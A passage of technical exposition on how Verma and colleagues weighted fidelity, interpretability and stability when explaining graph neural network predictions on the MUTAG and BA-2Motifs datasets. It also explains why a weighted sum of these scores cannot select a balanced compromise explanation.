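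Verma and colleagues tested different weights on two datasets. On MUTAG, raising the weight on fidelity from zero at first improved fidelity without reducing interpretability. Once fidelity had more than about 27 percent of the weight that the two share, fidelity kept improving but interpretability began to fall. Above about 64 percent, fidelity stopped improving and interpretability kept falling.

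On BA-2Motifs, familiarity and faithfulness rose and fell together. The library for that dataset contains exactly the two shapes that determine the label, so the most familiar subgraph is also the most faithful one. The MUTAG library has 20 chemical motifs that are only loosely related to the label. Someone who tested the method only on planted motifs would conclude that users never have to choose between familiarity and faithfulness.

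On MUTAG, changing the weight of the stability term had almost no effect beyond that of the balance between fidelity and interpretability. This is partly by design, because the term rewards similarity to explanations that scored well on the other two metrics.

A weighted sum also cannot select every reasonable compromise, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one explanation scores 0.9 on fidelity and 0.1 on interpretability, a second scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.45 on both. The third always totals 0.45, while the better of the other two always totals at least 0.50, so no choice of weights will select the third, even for a user who would prefer it. Plotting all three on a chart with one axis for each metric would let that user find it.
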